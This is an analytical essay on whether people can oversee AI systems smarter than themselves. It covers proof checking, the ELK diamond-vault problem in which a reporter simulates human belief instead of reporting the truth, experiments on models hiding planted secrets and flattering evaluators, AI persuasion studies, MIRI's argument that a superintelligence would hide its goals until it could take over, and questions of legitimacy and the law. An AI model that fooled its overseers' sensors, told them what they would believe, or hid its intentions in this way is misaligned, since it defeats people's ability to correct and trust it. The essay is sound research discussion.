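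Overseers could mix questions whose answers will soon be known with the others they ask the system. This would show whether it is generally accurate and honest about its confidence. But a system that predicts next month's hospital admissions very well could still be wrong about how the hospital should be run in 2060.

People can't check an answer to a question of value by waiting to see how it turns out. Suppose a machine recommends that a hospital choose treatments that give its patients less pain but fewer years of life. People can check its figures for both, but no later measurement will show whether the trade was right. They can ask for its reasons, look for contradictions, and compare its advice with cases they feel sure about. But if the reasons depend on a concept they don't have, they can rely only on their trust in the machine.

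These differences could grow. thezvi quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". If he is right, AI systems may improve fastest at questions with reliable checks. For other questions, developers may have to reward answers that human judges like, which could make a system more convincing without making it more accurate.

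### Whether people can check but never know

One could argue that checking a machine's proof doesn't give people knowledge at all:

1. To know a mathematical truth, somebody must grasp why it is true.
2. Nobody grasps why the machine's theorem is true.
3. People can therefore check the theorem but never know it.

A related debate began in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko pointed out in 1979 that no mathematician could survey the whole proof. He concluded that the theorem rested partly on a kind of experiment, because people had to trust that the computer had worked properly.

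Tymoczko's point seems right, but it concerns the kind of knowledge people have and doesn't show that they have none. The first premise of the argument is too strong, because most people know there is no largest prime number without being able to prove it, and everyone knows their date of birth only from other people.

Human understanding can also be less reliable than a machine's check. After Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced their proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998, 12 referees studied it for four years and said they were 99% certain it was correct, according to Xataka. Hales then started the project to check the proof by computer, which finished in 2014 and removed most of the doubt the referees had left.

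People's lack is therefore better described as one of understanding, which can be a serious loss even when they know that a result is true. William Thurston, a leading geometer, argued in 1994 that mathematicians mainly want to understand mathematics, and that theorems matter partly because they help people understand it. Someone who understands a proof can adapt it to new problems, notice when a similar claim is suspicious, and teach others to do the same.

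### Science that people cannot read

In Ted Chiang's 2000 short story in *Nature*, "metahumans" have taken over scientific research, and human scientists spend their careers trying to interpret the metahumans' findings. Mathematicians who worked on the Riemann proof in late 2026 were in a similar position, but they made rapid progress. They would never fully succeed in interpreting a concept outside H.

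Science could become unreadable well before that, simply because there is too much of it. If an expert needed a month to understand each of the 722 papers OpenAI released in October, understanding them all would take that expert about 60 years. Xena reports that three of the papers without Lean code had to be withdrawn because of a sign error. An error in a paper that nobody reads could go unnoticed much longer, and other papers might build on it.

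Machines can also extend each other's work before people have caught up. Root.cz reports that on 29 November, nine days after Alpöge's announcement, the company Axiom Math announced an extension of his method to other zeta functions. An independent check confirmed that Axiom's code compiled, but the code assumes three outside results without proving them, so someone still had to confirm that these assumptions matched the published theorems they came from.

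That kind of work requires people who know the subject well, and mathematicians usually gain that knowledge by studying proofs. If machines produced most new mathematics and few people tried to understand it, there might eventually be nobody who could tell whether a formal statement expressed the intended claim, even though computers could still check the proofs.

### What has to stay within human reach

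People can check a claim from a far more intelligent system if they understand the claim and have a test that does not depend on the system's honesty. The Riemann proof meets both conditions. So do a machine's claim to have found a cheaper delivery route, which the company can check by adding up the distances, and its claim that a drug shortens a fever, which a hospital can test. The reasoning behind each answer could be completely alien to the people checking it.

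People can't check some claims because they can't say exactly what would make those claims true. "This system will never do anything harmful" covers situations that nobody has thought of, and people may disagree about what counts as harm. An overseer can still check a narrower claim, such as that a program never sends a message outside the hospital's network, if engineers can state the rule precisely and prove that the program follows it.

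Formal proof is also of limited use when a claim is built from unfamiliar concepts, because someone still has to check the definitions. Xena gives the example of a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. Experts could do so with enough time.

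They could not do this with a concept outside H. Suppose a machine defined a new property of medical treatments in 10,000 lines of Lean and proved that a certain drug had it. Even if every checker accepted the proof, a hospital would still not know whether that was a reason to give anyone the drug. It could only test the drug on patients and see what happened.

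## When the system understands its overseers better than they understand it

A machine that contained human cognition could predict its overseer's conclusions, including which false reports the overseer would accept, but the overseer could not predict the machine's.

This makes honesty hard to train. Developers usually reward answers that people judge to be right, so a machine that can predict those judgments can earn the reward by reporting either what is true or what people will believe.

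### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. The vault is full of sensors and machinery too complicated for people to operate. The system's predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People watch some of the predicted videos and say which ones look good. The system learns to imitate their judgments, searches through many sequences of actions, and carries out the one whose predicted video it scores highest.

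People can't follow most of these sequences, so they judge by the video. The winning plan might keep a thief out, or it might let the thief leave a glass copy on the pedestal or tape a photograph over the lens. The video looks equally good in each case. Christiano and colleagues favour adding cameras, which would help, but don't want to rely on them. A capable enough planner might get around any set of sensors, and the owners would have to keep improving the sensors as their own security system got better at defeating them.

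However, the predictor must somehow take the photograph into account to predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft. The predictor therefore contains that information, and the task of getting it out is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. If people could get a truthful answer to "Is the diamond still in the room?", they could reject every plan that got a "no", even if nobody understood how the theft would work.

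"Diamond" and "room" are both well inside H, so the owners can understand the fact they need, but they have no reliable way to get the machine to report it.

### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious solution is to train an extra part of the system, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions. People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, so during training they might let a weak AI run the vault, since they could easily spot its attempts at tampering. They would hope the reporter stayed honest when a stronger AI took over.

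Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator locates the diamond and checks whether it is inside the room. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to predict what a person would believe after seeing them.

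| Situation | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief visibly takes it | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fools the camera | Yes | No | Yes |

The training data contain only situations like the first two rows. Let $z$ be the predictor's internal state, $a$ the actions, $v$ the video and $h(a,v)$ the answer a person would give. If $T$ is the translator, then

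$$T(z) = h(a,v) \quad \text{for every training example,}$$

and since the simulator's answer simply is $h(a,v)$, both reporters get a perfect score. Training compares answers with labels, so it has no reason to prefer the honest one.

Human error makes the problem worse. If people label 1,000 videos and get ten wrong, the translator answers all 1,000 correctly but scores 990, while the simulator reproduces the ten mistakes and scores 1,000.

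A system can become a human simulator only if it can model what people believe. AlphaZero could not, because it represents chess positions and nothing about the people who look at them. A system that contained human cognition would already have that model. But human cognition would also help the translator, which has to connect the predictor's state to the human concept of a diamond. Such a system could therefore learn either reporter, and something else has to determine which one training produces.

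### Attempts to favour the translator

Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that would work in every case they can think of. One person proposes a method, another describes a situation in which it would fail, and they start again.

One proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then supply the true answers. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws and the operator exploits flaw 9. An observer who checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 will see nothing wrong, so training will penalize a reporter that simulates this observer. But training could then produce a reporter that simulates a more careful observer who checks all 100. That reporter would still miss an attack that depended on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

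AI assistants could teach people more physics, but their explanations may not keep up with what AI systems can predict. Training a network to predict how proteins fold might take far less computation than training another system to explain why each one folds as it does.

Developers could also favour the simpler reporter. The human simulator needs a complete model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a sort of dictionary, so the translator is simpler as long as the dictionary is small. The dictionary grows as the machine's way of representing the world becomes larger and less like ours, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so at some point the simulator becomes simpler. Strange machine concepts could therefore cause trouble even when people ask only about ordinary things.

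The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a contest proposal that uses pairs of situations with identical videos, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator must give the same answer to both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter might earn this reward by responding to an irrelevant difference, such as the weather outside. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the center's later approach, which tries to distinguish predictions in which the diamond stays in the vault from those in which it only appears to.

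Nobody has found a method that meets the original standard. But the standard is very strict, since one conceivable failure rules a method out. Christiano and colleagues say that it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would find, so their argument shows that human simulators are possible, not that they are likely.

### What later work has found

Experiments suggest that real models fall between the two reporters. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by Collin Burns and others, who trained strong models on answers from weaker ones. The strong models corrected some of the weaker models' mistakes and copied others. Mistakes that follow a simple pattern, such as rewarding flattery, seem the hardest to avoid copying.

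Researchers can also find information inside a model that contradicts its answers. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes experiments by Alex Mallen and colleagues, who trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever a question contained a certain name, such as Bob. Probes on the middle layers could often recover the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies that suited a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to expose the secret was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue. In these studies the researchers could tell when they had found the error or the secret because they had planted it themselves. The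 owners of the vault would have no such way to check what they found.

Harris and colleagues try to use a model's ability to imagine its evaluator. They gave a small model one-digit addition problems with a user's answer, and the model had to label the answer right or wrong. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and accepting it earned $s$ points, with $s$ between 0.5 and 1.5. When $s$ was above 1, flattery earned more than the truth. Each problem came with a description of how suggestible the evaluator was. The final test described the evaluator as not suggestible at all, a description the model had never seen in training.

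The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. The method failed in three of nine runs, and adding one-digit numbers is very different from monitoring a vault. The method also depends on how the model represents a perfect evaluator. If it represents someone who is hard to flatter but doesn't know about the photograph over the lens, it will still report that the diamond is safe.

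Current models do not simulate humans especially well by default. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), models scored close to the maximum on every memory task. Even when told to act like people with limited memory, they did not closely match the 50 human participants. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models do not react as people do when a small change in wording alters the meaning of a question.

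Deliberate effort can narrow the gap. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) tested what readers learn from science news. People answered 35% of questions correctly, 41% incorrectly and 24% with "don't know", while a model answering directly got 92% right and never answered "don't know". After the researchers restricted the model's memory and gave it a way to express doubt, it got 39% right and 31% wrong, and answered "don't know" to 30%. These totals match the human ones fairly well, but a human simulator would also have to predict which questions people get wrong. Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, shows that training on human choices can help with this too, and a reporter is trained on exactly this kind of data.

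### Persuasion experiments

A system can change people's minds without a complete model of them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI model without being told which, and rated it again. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders shifted participants' ratings, relative to a non-political chat, and how many more points the AI models shifted them.

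| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation, and the best performer won £1,000. For the coaching, they spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement after this was too small to distinguish from chance.

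In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude raised it by about 21 pence.

The evidence suggests that the models out-persuaded the debaters because they wrote more and faster, rather than because they understood people better. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were almost entirely unable to tell when their partner was making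 inaccurate claims.

These results are therefore stronger evidence that AI systems can persuade people than that they can model how people think. This is partly good news for overseers, who can easily limit the length and speed of a system's messages. But it also means that a system could mislead an overseer without special insight into human psychology, by making more claims than the overseer has time to check.

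The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, with at most £1 at stake. An auditor who has a week, a checklist and colleagues to consult should be harder to persuade, though nobody tested this.

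Horvitz and West (2026) describe a widening gap between what AI learns about people and what people learn about AI. The gap may be widening partly because models change faster than people do. A developer can use this year's conversations to train next year's model, but researchers who have spent a year studying one model may have to start again with its successor. The gap is mostly in information, so more research could reduce it.

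### From asymmetry to catastrophe

Some people think that a large enough cognitive asymmetry would end in disaster. Their argument needs at least five premises:

1. A superintelligence would have every human concept and others besides.
2. It could therefore find strategies that people cannot anticipate.
3. People could not check the results of those strategies well enough to stop the harmful ones.
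4. Its goals would differ from theirs in ways that matter.
5. It would have the power to act on those goals.

The best-known version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI will not stop at human level, that a superintelligence would persistently pursue goals, probably the wrong ones, and that the expected result is human extinction. MIRI's research leaders put the probability of extinction above 90% unless governments take aggressive action soon.

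MIRI's argument doesn't rely on containment. As a minimum, MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people do, which would give them nearly 200 years of thinking every week. Such scientists could be extremely dangerous even with only human concepts, so doubts about concepts beyond human reach do little to weaken the argument. People might be able to exploit gaps in containment, as amateurs do when they beat KataGo with a ring of stones, but nobody could count on finding such a gap in time.

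MIRI compares the world to a chess game with far more possible moves, in which people could foresee a hundred kinds of attack and still miss most of them. The comparison leaves out the experiments that even a very fast machine would have to wait for. MIRI accepts that thinking faster doesn't make experiments run faster, but replies that a fast thinker could avoid most of the slow tests by using simulations, as designers of space probes do. This is plausible where the underlying science is well understood, but less so for predicting something like a foreign government's reaction.

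MIRI also argues that training on human ratings stops working once people can't understand the solutions they are rating. The Riemann proof shows that people can sometimes check a solution without understanding it. But a proof checker doesn't answer MIRI's further argument that a system that wanted power could behave well until it had a real opportunity to take over, so tests without such an opportunity would reveal little. MIRI compares this to trying to learn whether someone would abuse real power by watching them play a board game.

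### Where the motive would come from

The first three premises give the system no reason to harm anyone. A doctor who understands a patient's illness far better than the patient does could easily deceive them, but usually doesn't want to.

People often conflate being vulnerable to exploitation with being likely to be exploited. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks public arguments about AI risk into chains of claims. In one chain, a superintelligence has goals that leave no place for humans. In another, the intelligence gap alone is the danger, because a much more intelligent entity can predict and exploit people, who then cannot control it. The second chain shows that people would be vulnerable, but it gives no reason to expect exploitation.

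Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* takes that reason from two other ideas it treats as already established. Orthogonality is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that energy, money and survival are useful for most goals, so systems with very different goals would seek the same things. Orthogonality alone is no reason for pessimism, since it also allows a superintelligence with excellent goals.

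MIRI therefore needs an argument that the goals will go wrong. It points out that developers train a model until it behaves well rather than writing its goals directly, and that training can produce goals the trainer did not intend. Evolution "trained" humans to have surviving offspring, but humans developed a taste for sugar and fat, which served them well until people invented sweets.

The usual objection is that "wrong" covers a wide range. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree, but explains why sceptics see a large step from there to systems whose goals would lead them to disempower humanity permanently. An assistant that flatters its users is misaligned, for example, but that gives it no reason to seize power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) defends the argument from instrumental convergence as credible,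 without claiming that anyone has shown it to be sound.

A small error in a system's goals could still matter a great deal. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a restaurant whose system values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Among the physically possible plans, the one that scores highest maximizes the number of meals at the complete expense of satisfaction. The paper proves that catastrophic goals of this kind exist for a wide range of tests and environments, but notes that this doesn't show how likely they are.

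The motive could also come from people. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger is the power a superintelligence would confer, whether or not it escaped control. On this view, a perfectly obedient system could cause a catastrophe if the wrong person gave the orders, and fixing the machine's own goals wouldn't prevent this.

A system with excellent goals would be just as hard to understand as one with terrible goals. Suppose two machines each propose a drug programme that depends on attribute C, which the nurse has no concept of. One machine's goal is to cure the patients, and the other's is to get rid of them. The nurse can't follow either plan, and both come with a convincing summary. Her failure to understand a plan is therefore no evidence that the machine behind it is hostile. An honest machine could volunteer for tests and point out weaknesses in its own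 plan, but a dishonest one that could predict the nurse's reactions might do the same whenever this did little to hinder its goal.

### Power to act

MIRI accepts that a superintelligence sealed in a box with nobody to talk to could do no harm, but points out that it would also be useless, and that companies build these systems to give them access to the world. MIRI expects a superintelligence to hide its intentions until it is sure of winning, and then to defeat humanity for the same reason a modern army would defeat an eleventh-century one.

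One commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *The Problem* objects that this case relies on very fast progress from human-level AI to superintelligence. If that progress took several years, people might have time to study systems slightly more capable than themselves and get some useful work out of them. MIRI considers it unsafe to give unaligned systems work as difficult as alignment research.

An AI can also be given partial access, between a sealed box and complete freedom. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows, in a mathematical model, that limiting an AI's capabilities by the right amount can prevent a catastrophe and still produce valuable results, even if the AI's objective is wrong. The difficulty in practice would be finding the right limit before exceeding it.

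An argument with several premises can be weaker than any one of them. If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be $0.8^5$, or about 33%. For that chance to reach 90%, each premise would need a probability of about 98%. This calculation somewhat understates MIRI's case, because the argument doesn't need containment and there may be other routes to catastrophe. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) divides a closely related MIRI argument into four claims that must all hold. It adds that the case for an immediate international ban needs two more, which MIRI defends much less fully: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that it has to come now.

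High confidence in the opposite view is no easier to defend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it "hard to be extremely confident" either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. MIRI's arguments about goals and power are serious enough that anyone who assigns the risk a low probability needs to defend that estimate too.

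### When partial understanding is enough

The argument is that people can't check results well enough to stop the harmful ones, but doing so may require much less than full understanding. The owners of the vault need only a true answer to one question about a diamond, not knowledge of everything the predictor represents.

Even an unreliable answer could help. Suppose one in every 100 plans hides a theft, and a reporter catches 90% of these but wrongly rejects 5% of the honest plans. Out of 10,000 plans, 9,405 honest ones and ten that hide thefts would pass. The chance that a plan the owners accept hides a theft would fall from one in 100 to about one in 940, and they would lose only one in 20 honest plans.

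That calculation assumes that the system isn't looking for plans that pass the check. If it picks whichever of the 10,000 plans the owners rate highest, and a hidden theft happens to rate well, it may choose one of the ten thefts that the reporter misses. The same thing can happen more slowly if developers keep retraining the system until the reporter no longer flags its plans. The owners would do better to keep the reporter out of both the search and the training, use it only to veto finished plans, and investigate what the system was doing after each veto.

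## Contesting decisions whose reasons people cannot follow

An overseer's veto protects people only from the mistakes the overseer notices. People affected by a decision may notice other mistakes, so they need a way to contest it, meaning to challenge it with a real chance of changing it.

Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide how much home care disabled residents receive, and it cuts one woman's care from 30 hours a week to 20. She could contest three things:

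- The outcome: with 20 hours, she can't get out of bed on two days of the week.
- The reasons: the system counted her son as a carer, but he moved away in March.
- The authority: a social worker should make this decision, even if the system usually makes it well.

She only needs to know what happened to her to contest the outcome, but she has to understand the reasons to contest them. She can show that her son has moved, but if the system cut her hours because of an attribute no human can grasp, she can't argue that she lacks it or that it shouldn't matter. She can contest the system's authority without understanding how it works, but only if some institution can take the decision away from it.

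Winning on one point may not help with the others. The city could restore her hours but leave the same faulty rule in place for everyone else.

### What theories of authority require

Political philosophers disagree about what gives anyone the right to make binding decisions for other people. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. In his view, officials must justify their use of power with public reasons, which all citizens can follow and assess. "God revealed it to me" is not a public reason, even if it is true, because other citizens can't check it. "The machine worked it out" may fail for the same reason. But Rawls applied this standard mainly to constitutional questions and basic justice, so it may not require that the woman be able to follow every step of a formula for care hours.

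Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's life, even if it never does. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because nothing protects the slave if the master's mood changes. For Pettit, citizens escape domination by the state only if they share control over it and can contest what it does. To contest the state's actions, they must be able to recognise arbitrary treatment.

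Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority is more favourable to machines. Raz asks in *The Problem of Authority* what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. Roughly, he answers that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by following their own judgment. For example, somebody with a nut allergy already has a reason to avoid nuts, and will avoid them better by following food labels than by smelling the food. They don't need to know how the factory tests for nuts, but they need some evidence that the labels are reliable.

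David Estlund argues that knowledge does not by itself confer authority. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he calls inferring authority from knowledge the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In an exchange on Cato Unbound (2006), he considers a proposal to give economists extra votes. He thinks this would be unjustified even if economists do know best, because some reasonable citizens could doubt that they do. But in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), he adds that his question sometimes has a satisfactory answer. An excellent record at setting care hours would not by itself give the city's system authority over the woman, but an elected council's decision to use the system might.

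### Cognitive comparability

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories like these tacitly assume a rough parity of cognitive architecture between those who govern and those they govern, which he calls cognitive comparability. Without it, he thinks, citizens could not follow Rawls's public reasons, recognise the interference Pettit worries about, or judge whether an authority of the kind Raz describes was serving them well.

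To test the assumption, he imagines a superintelligence with one limited job, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the system, and must periodically renew its mandate. He also assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job. He then evaluates the arrangement on six dimensions and treats each as a necessary condition:

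| Dimension | Question | Main problem | What might solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does it have a right to decide? | Citizens can't follow its reasons | New theory |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself and face consequences? | Overseers can't evaluate its explanations | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | It may be able to get around their controls | Technical progress, though this is disputed |
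| Non-domination | Can people contest and control what it does? | The gap in ability gives it power they can't control | New theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't? | It does almost everything better, so its mandate keeps growing | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Can society cope if it fails? | Too much depends on one system | Better institutions |

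Rost classes the failures in legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience as structural, meaning they would persist however engineers built the system. He thinks institutions could repair the failures in subsidiarity and resilience, for example by having independent reviewers enforce the limits of the mandate and having several systems check one another. He thinks philosophers need new theories to address legitimacy and non-domination. Nobody has worked out what it would mean to justify a decision to people who cannot understand the justification, or for people to control something permanently far more capable than they are.

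He also argues that separate checks would begin to fail together. A central bank may explain its reasoning poorly, but legislators can still question its governor and the government can still appoint a new one. With a superintelligence, each check would depend on whether overseers could evaluate the system's performance. Three independent checks that each miss one bad decision in ten would all miss only one in a thousand, but three that rely on the same ability to understand the system could all miss the same one in ten.

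One objection is that a machine was bound to fail standards designed for human democracies. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same six dimensions. This shows that the dimensions can distinguish between human institutions, but not that they are the right ones for a machine. His better reply is that some of the failures may reveal limits in the theories as well as faults in the arrangement.

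A more serious problem is that "comparability" could mean two things. His definition concerns cognitive architecture, but most of his argument requires only that overseers can evaluate what the system does. A similar architecture is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. People can tell whether a chess program won even though it works nothing like a human mind, and a child can't judge a tax lawyer's advice despite having the same kind of brain.

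His claim about legitimacy also depends on the difference between opacity, which better tools could remove, and incomprehensibility, where people could not follow the reasoning even with full access to it. He expects incomprehensibility because he thinks a superintelligence's advantage would come from operations that humans can't perform. But much of that advantage might come from speed instead, in which case people could follow the superintelligence's reasons if they had enough time. He accepts that the problem would no longer require new theory if it turned out to be only opacity.

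The claim about domination is also hasty, because a system's power over people depends on what they let it control as well as on how clever it is. For example, a brilliant adviser does not dominate people who are free to ignore it.

### The threat of algocracy

Similar worries arise about systems far below superintelligence. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for governance in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part. He is less concerned with secret data collection than with systems whose workings people can't understand. His argument is short:

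1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and understand them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. This reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of the procedures.

He illustrates the second premise with Amazon warehouses where an algorithm assigns each item to any free shelf space, so a book may sit beside a saucepan. Workers understand that this saves space, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. Danaher fears that public decisions could become like this, and he doesn't think knowing a system's general purpose is enough. The woman should be able to examine and criticise the factors the city's system uses, not just know that it "matches care to need".

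He doesn't conclude that governments should stop using such systems. Algorithms can find patterns of tax evasion that understaffed agencies miss, and careful design might make them less biased than officials. He thinks people have to weigh these benefits against the loss of participation and understanding.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* responds to *The Threat of Algocracy* by arguing that opacity undermines a government's legitimacy only when it results in violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. On this view, the woman's complaint might be that she had no chance to correct the record about her son, and not that the system was hard to understand. This seems right for minor decisions, since hardly anyone knows how a city times its traffic lights and few people mind. But if citizens have a right to reasons for serious decisions, the two views have similar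 consequences in her case.

### How a novice can choose between experts

Someone who can't assess a decision can ask an expert, but experts disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could justifiably trust one expert over another, and considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, ratings and credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

A novice usually can't judge two experts' arguments directly but may notice that one answers every objection while the other answers none. Goldman considers this a real but delicate sign of expertise, since a practised debater can seem better informed than they are. Comparing replies in this way would be a poor way to judge a system that was very good at persuading people.

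Agreement is less helpful than it looks, because experts may be copying each other. Let H be the claim at issue, and let X and Y stand for the first and second expert's endorsement of it. The novice should multiply the odds that H is true by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}.$$

Suppose each expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and the novice initially gives H a 50% chance of being true. One endorsement should raise the novice's confidence to 80%, and a second, independent one should raise it to about 94%. But if the second expert always repeats the first, the second fraction equals 1 and the novice should stay at 80%. Ten copies of one AI model that all approve the woman's care plan therefore provide little more evidence than a single copy.

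Evidence of bias is often easier to find. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

He thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. An ordinary person can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether the astronomers were right. Novices can assess a machine the same way, as long as its answers eventually become easy to check.

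### Central banks, courts, doctors and guardians

People already live under many authorities whose reasons they can't fully follow. Few citizens could evaluate a central bank's forecasting models, but they can see whether prices are rising faster than the bank's target. This is good evidence that people can hold an institution to account by its results. However, legislators also have their own economists, some of whom could have worked at the bank. No human staff would have expertise comparable to a superintelligence's.

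Judges give written reasons, and a higher court can overturn their decisions. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, but required warnings about its limits and barred judges from letting it determine a sentence. A judge can follow that rule with COMPAS, because later research found it no more accurate than untrained volunteers. Rost points out that people could have understood COMPAS if its developer hadn't kept it a trade secret. The rule would be much harder to follow with a system that was nearly always right for reasons the judge couldn't understand. The judge could still legally disagree but would hardly ever have good grounds to.

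A patient who doesn't understand a diagnosis can see a second doctor, and if the treatment goes wrong, other doctors can examine the records. The patient can also refuse treatment. A resident can't refuse a city's decision in the same way, so a machine that decides for people needs much stronger justification than one that advises them.

The closest comparison is with guardianship. Somebody with advanced dementia may be unable to tell whether their guardian sold their house for a fair price. In many countries a court supervises guardians and can demand accounts from them or replace them. This can protect people who cannot contest anything themselves, so governance can be good even when one party's cognitive abilities far exceed the other's, as long as someone can judge the guardian on the other person's behalf.

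With a superintelligence, that someone might have to be another machine. Guardianship is also meant for people who can't make certain decisions for themselves. The political scientist Robert Dahl criticised it as a model for government partly because no group of people has the knowledge it would require. Rost notes that a superintelligence might have it, which would leave only the deeper objections. Estlund's question is one of these, because competent adults could reasonably refuse to be wards of even an excellent guardian.

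### What European law requires

The European Union's 1995 data protection directive, which Danaher discusses, gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The General Data Protection Regulation replaced the directive in 2018 and contains a similar right.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including many that decide who receives public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, resist relying too much on that output, override it, and stop the system.

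Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as public benefits and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect until the rules that define those systems apply.

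An explanation under Article 86 could reveal the mistake about the woman's son. But if the system relied on a concept outside H, the city could offer only an approximation, which might be wrong in her case. On a strict reading of Article 14, nobody could use such a system for high-risk decisions, because no overseer could interpret its output correctly. On a looser reading, an overseer might only need to know what action each output calls for.

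These provisions mainly help people contest outcomes and reasons. The Act bans a few uses of AI, including some kinds of social scoring, but whether a city should let a machine set care hours at all remains mostly a political question.

### Contesting by outcome

People who can't follow a system's reasons could contest its decisions by their results. A resident whose care hours were cut may not be able to show that the cut led to her fall, since she might have fallen anyway, but comparing large groups can give stronger evidence. Suppose a city randomly chooses 1,000 residents to keep their old hours and 1,000 to receive the system's new ones. If 100 people in the first group and 150 in the second go to hospital, the probability of a difference at least that large would be below one in a thousand if the new hours had no effect. The residents would then have a strong case against the new hours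 without knowing how the system chose them.

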